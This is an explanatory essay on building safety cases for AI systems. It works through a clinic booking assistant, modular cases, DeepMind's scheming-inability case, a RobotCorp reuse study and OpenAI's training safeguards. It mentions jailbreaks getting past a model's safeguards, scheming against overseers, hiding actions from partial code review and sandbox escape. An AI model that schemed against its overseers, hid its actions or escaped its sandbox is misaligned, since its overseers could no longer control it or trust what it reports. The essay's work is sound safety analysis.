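Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after a fire at the Windscale plant in 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after their own disasters. The regulator sets a goal, and the company that builds or runs the system has to show how it meets that goal. This suits a fast-changing technology, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. But a developer writing a safety case for a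 general-purpose model has no stated use or environment to put in it.

### A safety case for the clinic

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a common format for safety cases. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

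The clinic's supplier might start with the top claim that "the assistant is acceptably safe for booking, moving and cancelling routine visits by registered patients at this clinic." The supplier would then use its hazard analysis to derive the smaller claims underneath, three of which appear here.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What the argument needs from the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one email in 10,000 leads to a wrong cancellation | The assistant proposes a wrong cancellation in at most one email in 1,000, and the receptionist catches nine in ten | 3,000 randomly chosen emails from last year with no wrong proposal; a trial with 100 planted mistakes | Next year's emails resemble last year's, and the receptionist stays as attentive as she was in the trial |
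| Patients who mention a symptom keep their visit until a member of staff has read the email | The calendar software refuses any cancellation that the receptionist hasn't confirmed | Tests of the calendar software | The receptionist reads the email itself, and patients with an emergency telephone instead of writing |
| A misleading email can affect only one patient's visits | The software gives the assistant access only to the visits of a confirmed sender | A review of the permissions; attempted attacks | The telephone numbers in the patients' records are correct |

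If the receptionist misses no more than four of the 100 planted mistakes, the supplier can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than one in ten. The email test also gives 95% confidence. Either conclusion could be wrong, so the supplier's confidence in the combined figure of one in 10,000 may be as low as 90%.

At 50,000 emails a year, the first claim allows five wrong cancellations. Somebody at the clinic has to decide whether that is acceptable. Lee and colleagues note that people often argue by comparison when an AI system has no agreed standard to meet. If the receptionist wrongly cancelled 20 visits last year without the assistant, five would be an improvement. But nobody ever certified the old way of working as safe, which weakens the argument.

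Writing down the last column exposes a weak assumption. The man with chest pain emailed instead of calling, and other patients may do the same at night. The supplier would need to add an automatic reply with the emergency number and check whether patients act on it.

Without knowing about the clinic, the developer of the rented model couldn't write the same safety case. It couldn't make the claims about symptoms and misleading emails, because they depend on calendar software that the developer didn't write and doesn't control. The figure "one email in 10,000" is also meaningless without a known stream of emails and a receptionist to check the result. The test of 3,000 emails still shows that the model handled those emails correctly, but the developer can't tell from it how the model would perform at a law firm. The developer also can't define "acceptable", since a transplant centre might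 not tolerate five wrong cancellations a year.

### A case for the model alone

A developer can choose a different top claim. Habli and colleagues adapt an earlier proposal to claim that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model isn't able to cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. Those controls might include safeguards, evidence that the model behaves in a trustworthy way, or oversight by other AI systems that people have reason to trust.

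An argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm needs the least information about customers, as with the capability thresholds described earlier. But the argument fails once a later model, or better software around the same model, provides that ability.

The developer then has to rely on safeguards, for which the evidence is usually weaker. Habli and colleagues discuss the British and American AI safety institutes' pre-release evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. The American results showed that jailbreaks could get the model to assist with potentially harmful requests despite its safeguards. For any model, the safety implications of such a result again depend on the environment.

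Even an argument about a model's abilities can depend on where the model is used, as Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 shows. Google DeepMind argued that the model, when used inside the company, was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises the published paper for not describing the system. Reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. The paper also gave few details about which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight.

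These details affect the conclusion. A model may be able to hide its actions from a team that reads one in every hundred lines of its code, even if it can't hide them from a team that reads every line.

Habli and colleagues suggest a more modest aim. Developers should show with high confidence that their models don't do things like hide abilities during tests or undermine oversight, without calling the models safe or unsafe. Engineers would then assess safety as soon as they know where people will use the model. This gives developers something useful to show without making a safety claim they can't support.

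### Passing evidence from developer to customer

The supplier could then use the developer's findings in its own safety case. McDermid and colleagues' distinction between upstream and downstream work suggests this kind of modular case, and the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument gives it a structure. McDermid, Jia and Habli co-wrote both papers, so the two aren't independent support for the idea.

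The BIG argument has four kinds of module:

| Module | What its authors must argue | Who might write it for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom are fairly shared | The clinic, with its patients |
| System safety | The whole system is safe enough, both inside its operating boundary and when it leaves it | The supplier |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one job meets the safety requirements for that job | The supplier, if it trains the model further |
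| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities don't cause unacceptable outcomes | The developer |

Each module supports the ones above it, and engineers should be able to trace a harm at the top to a requirement and a test at the bottom. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can harm a patient. The original system recommended large changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients made them in 3%. The engineers penalised large changes during training and gave the model information about the previous dose. The new version recommended them in 8% of cases.

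Those engineers could trace a clinical hazard into the model's training because they controlled both. The clinic's supplier can't do this because it rents its model. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) considers engineers who build closed general-purpose models into safety-critical systems, such as clinical chatbots and self-driving cars that explain their decisions. It warns that developers can make these models in ways more complex than established, context-specific methods were designed to handle. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also defines a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context. A developer's module is therefore only part of a safety case until somebody connects it to a context.

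*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week attempt by a team of four to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case as one component of a safety case for a hypothetical company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp's robots work beside people in factories and laboratories, and the company wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its software.

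The parts didn't fit together, partly because Google DeepMind's argument applied to use inside Google and relied on oversight there that RobotCorp might not have. The two companies also meant different things by harm. The team took "severe harm" in the original case to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. A software fault that cost $500 million would be consistent with Google DeepMind's claim but 50 times RobotCorp's limit. RobotCorp also couldn't use a dollar threshold to work out how likely a robot was to injure a worker.

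RobotCorp is fictional, and one of the paper's authors also led the external review of Google DeepMind's case, so the two criticisms overlap. However, the mismatch in scope and scale is clear from the claims themselves. Car makers manage a similar mismatch by checking a supplier's assumptions about a "safety element out of context", but they need those assumptions in writing.

To use a developer's module, the clinic's supplier would need at least the following:

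| Evidence from the developer | What the supplier would do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, settings, tools and guardrails in each test | Check that it is renting the system that the developer tested |
| Results for each type of task, with the number of tests and failures | Estimate a failure rate for the clinic's own mix of emails |
| The size and kind of harm that each claim covers | See which of the clinic's hazards the developer left out |
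| Assumptions about human checks and other protections | Provide those protections or reject the claim |
| Known weaknesses, including attacks that worked | Set permissions and write its own tests |
| Notice of changes, and time on the old version | Repeat its tests before patients meet the new model |

The last row matters because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a model's owner may update it without the customer's control or even knowledge.

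Barrett and colleagues found that developers do not currently give their customers component safety cases. Developers publish test results, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found evaluation reports hard to interpret because they omit details. It also describes an OECD study of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice. Earlier proposals gave this problem little attention. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), for example, left out the downstream companies that build products on the models.

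### A case for each application

Khlaaf advises writing an operating boundary for each intended use, which leads to a separate safety case for each application and no general verdict on the model's safety. This approach best fits the traditional definition of a safety case, because each claim is made for a specific environment.

After the component case failed, RobotCorp's team narrowed the plan from general use across the company to one coding agent for the product developers. They also widened their description of the system to include the software development process and the robots' surroundings, where they could add more checks. These changes made the argument feasible but didn't justify deployment. The team instead considered whether RobotCorp should invest in better controls and collect evidence for a later decision.

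The clinic can go further because ordinary software limits what its assistant can do, however badly the model behaves. The supplier can measure the assistant's wrong proposals itself. It would still want notice of updates, but needs little else from the developer. RobotCorp has a harder problem because a program that controls a robot may contain a subtle fault that passes every check. Knowing what kinds of fault the model tends to introduce would help RobotCorp's reviewers considerably.

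Separate safety cases would also repeat a lot of work. A thousand clinics using the same assistant could share most of one argument, provided each checked that its staff and patients matched the assumptions. But the clinics' safety cases couldn't cover every danger. No clinic could show that the model won't help someone elsewhere make a weapon, or notice that the same fault would affect all the clinics at once. The developer has to address those dangers even if every application has an excellent safety case.

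For now, a company that wants to use a general model where it could hurt people should probably write its own safety case and rely as little as possible on the model. A modular case would be better in principle, because it would use what the developer knows, but the company can't build one until the developer supplies the evidence.

### What developers have promised

Developers have the best chance of writing a conventional safety case for training, because they control the training environment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is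 difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the proposed safeguards. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models train) with partly trained versions of the model, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A monitoring system should alert a person on call and be able to pause the training run automatically.

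According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also recommend that several senior managers review the safety argument and that each be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for training should answer for the argument and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. A veto could have helped before the Hugging Face break-in, when staff saw warnings but let the tests go on, though all these reviewers would still work for the company that wants the model.

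OpenAI's September guidelines covered neither internal nor external deployment. By 18 November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before employees could use a research model and again before customers could, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach.

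OpenAI can inspect a sandbox and use what it finds as evidence in its safety case. That sandbox no longer protects anyone when a customer connects the released model to a company's email. OpenAI says that it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on system-level controls as access widens. Its safety case then has the same problem as everyone else's, because customers decide what the model can access.

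Habli and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic had already published preliminary safety cases and used them as a main way to carry out its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities.

In a proposal that the press reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said all AI companies should be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering the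 requirement. The proposal also left open who would enforce the requirement.

### What the law asks for

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who follow it commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. METR (2025) describes how a developer makes decisions under such a framework. The developer compares its risk assessment with a set of risk tiers, checks how well its protections work and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. It goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

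Under the code, a developer also submits a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A safety case could meet this requirement. Sharing the conditions with customers would be especially useful, since a customer could bring one about by adding a tool.

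OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and California's law on frontier models. It applies to released models and to some internal uses where a model might get around oversight. The framework addresses catastrophic and systemic risks, so a justification under it could be sound without covering cancelled appointments.

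An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 brings in an outside auditor. How much the audit adds depends on what the auditor has to judge. If a developer promised to run ten tests, an auditor can confirm that it ran them. Deciding whether those tests justify releasing the model is much harder, and the auditor needs the developer's argument for release as well as the test results.

### Arguing against the case

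People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This confirmation bias is a long-standing objection to safety cases. Habli and colleagues recall that after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review highlighted the danger of safety cases becoming paperwork that does little for safety. They also acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have mostly adopted safety cases because the idea seems sensible.

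One proposed remedy is an opposing risk case, in which a second team that gains nothing from the product's release collects the best evidence that the system will hurt somebody. At the clinic, this team might ask what happens when the receptionist is on holiday and a temporary worker confirms all the cancellations without reading them. It might also point out that a violent partner could have changed the telephone number in a patient's record. The supplier would then have to answer with evidence or change the system.

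Barrett and colleagues build similar challenges into the safety case itself. They have assessors look for "defeaters", facts that would undermine a claim, and ask whether its writers left out awkward evidence or played down an expert's disagreement. Assessors also ask whether the argument succeeds only because somebody narrowed the system's boundary. This last question is useful for checking the clinic's case, which would look much stronger if the supplier simply declared urgent emails out of scope.

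They also compared RobotCorp's case with advice from another field, the British government's guidance on dishonest employees. This revealed that the team had not considered that a coding agent could help a malicious employee reach restricted data. Their own review of the argument had missed this risk.

A safety case can also persuade people who don't understand it, particularly if an AI system wrote it. Barrett and colleagues want the person who approves a system to explain the argument without automated help and to find the flaw in a plausible but faulty version. That person would also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. The researchers haven't yet tried these tests on decision-makers, so it isn't known how well they work.

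Evidence can also have an expiry date, so that people don't keep relying on a safety case after the facts have changed. The clinic's email test might expire after a year, or as soon as the developer changes the model. The trial of the receptionist's attention would expire when someone else takes over her job. If the supplier hadn't repeated a test by then, the assistant would go back to drafting replies for a person to approve. The supplier would still need to run its 200 test emails every night to detect model updates that nobody announced.
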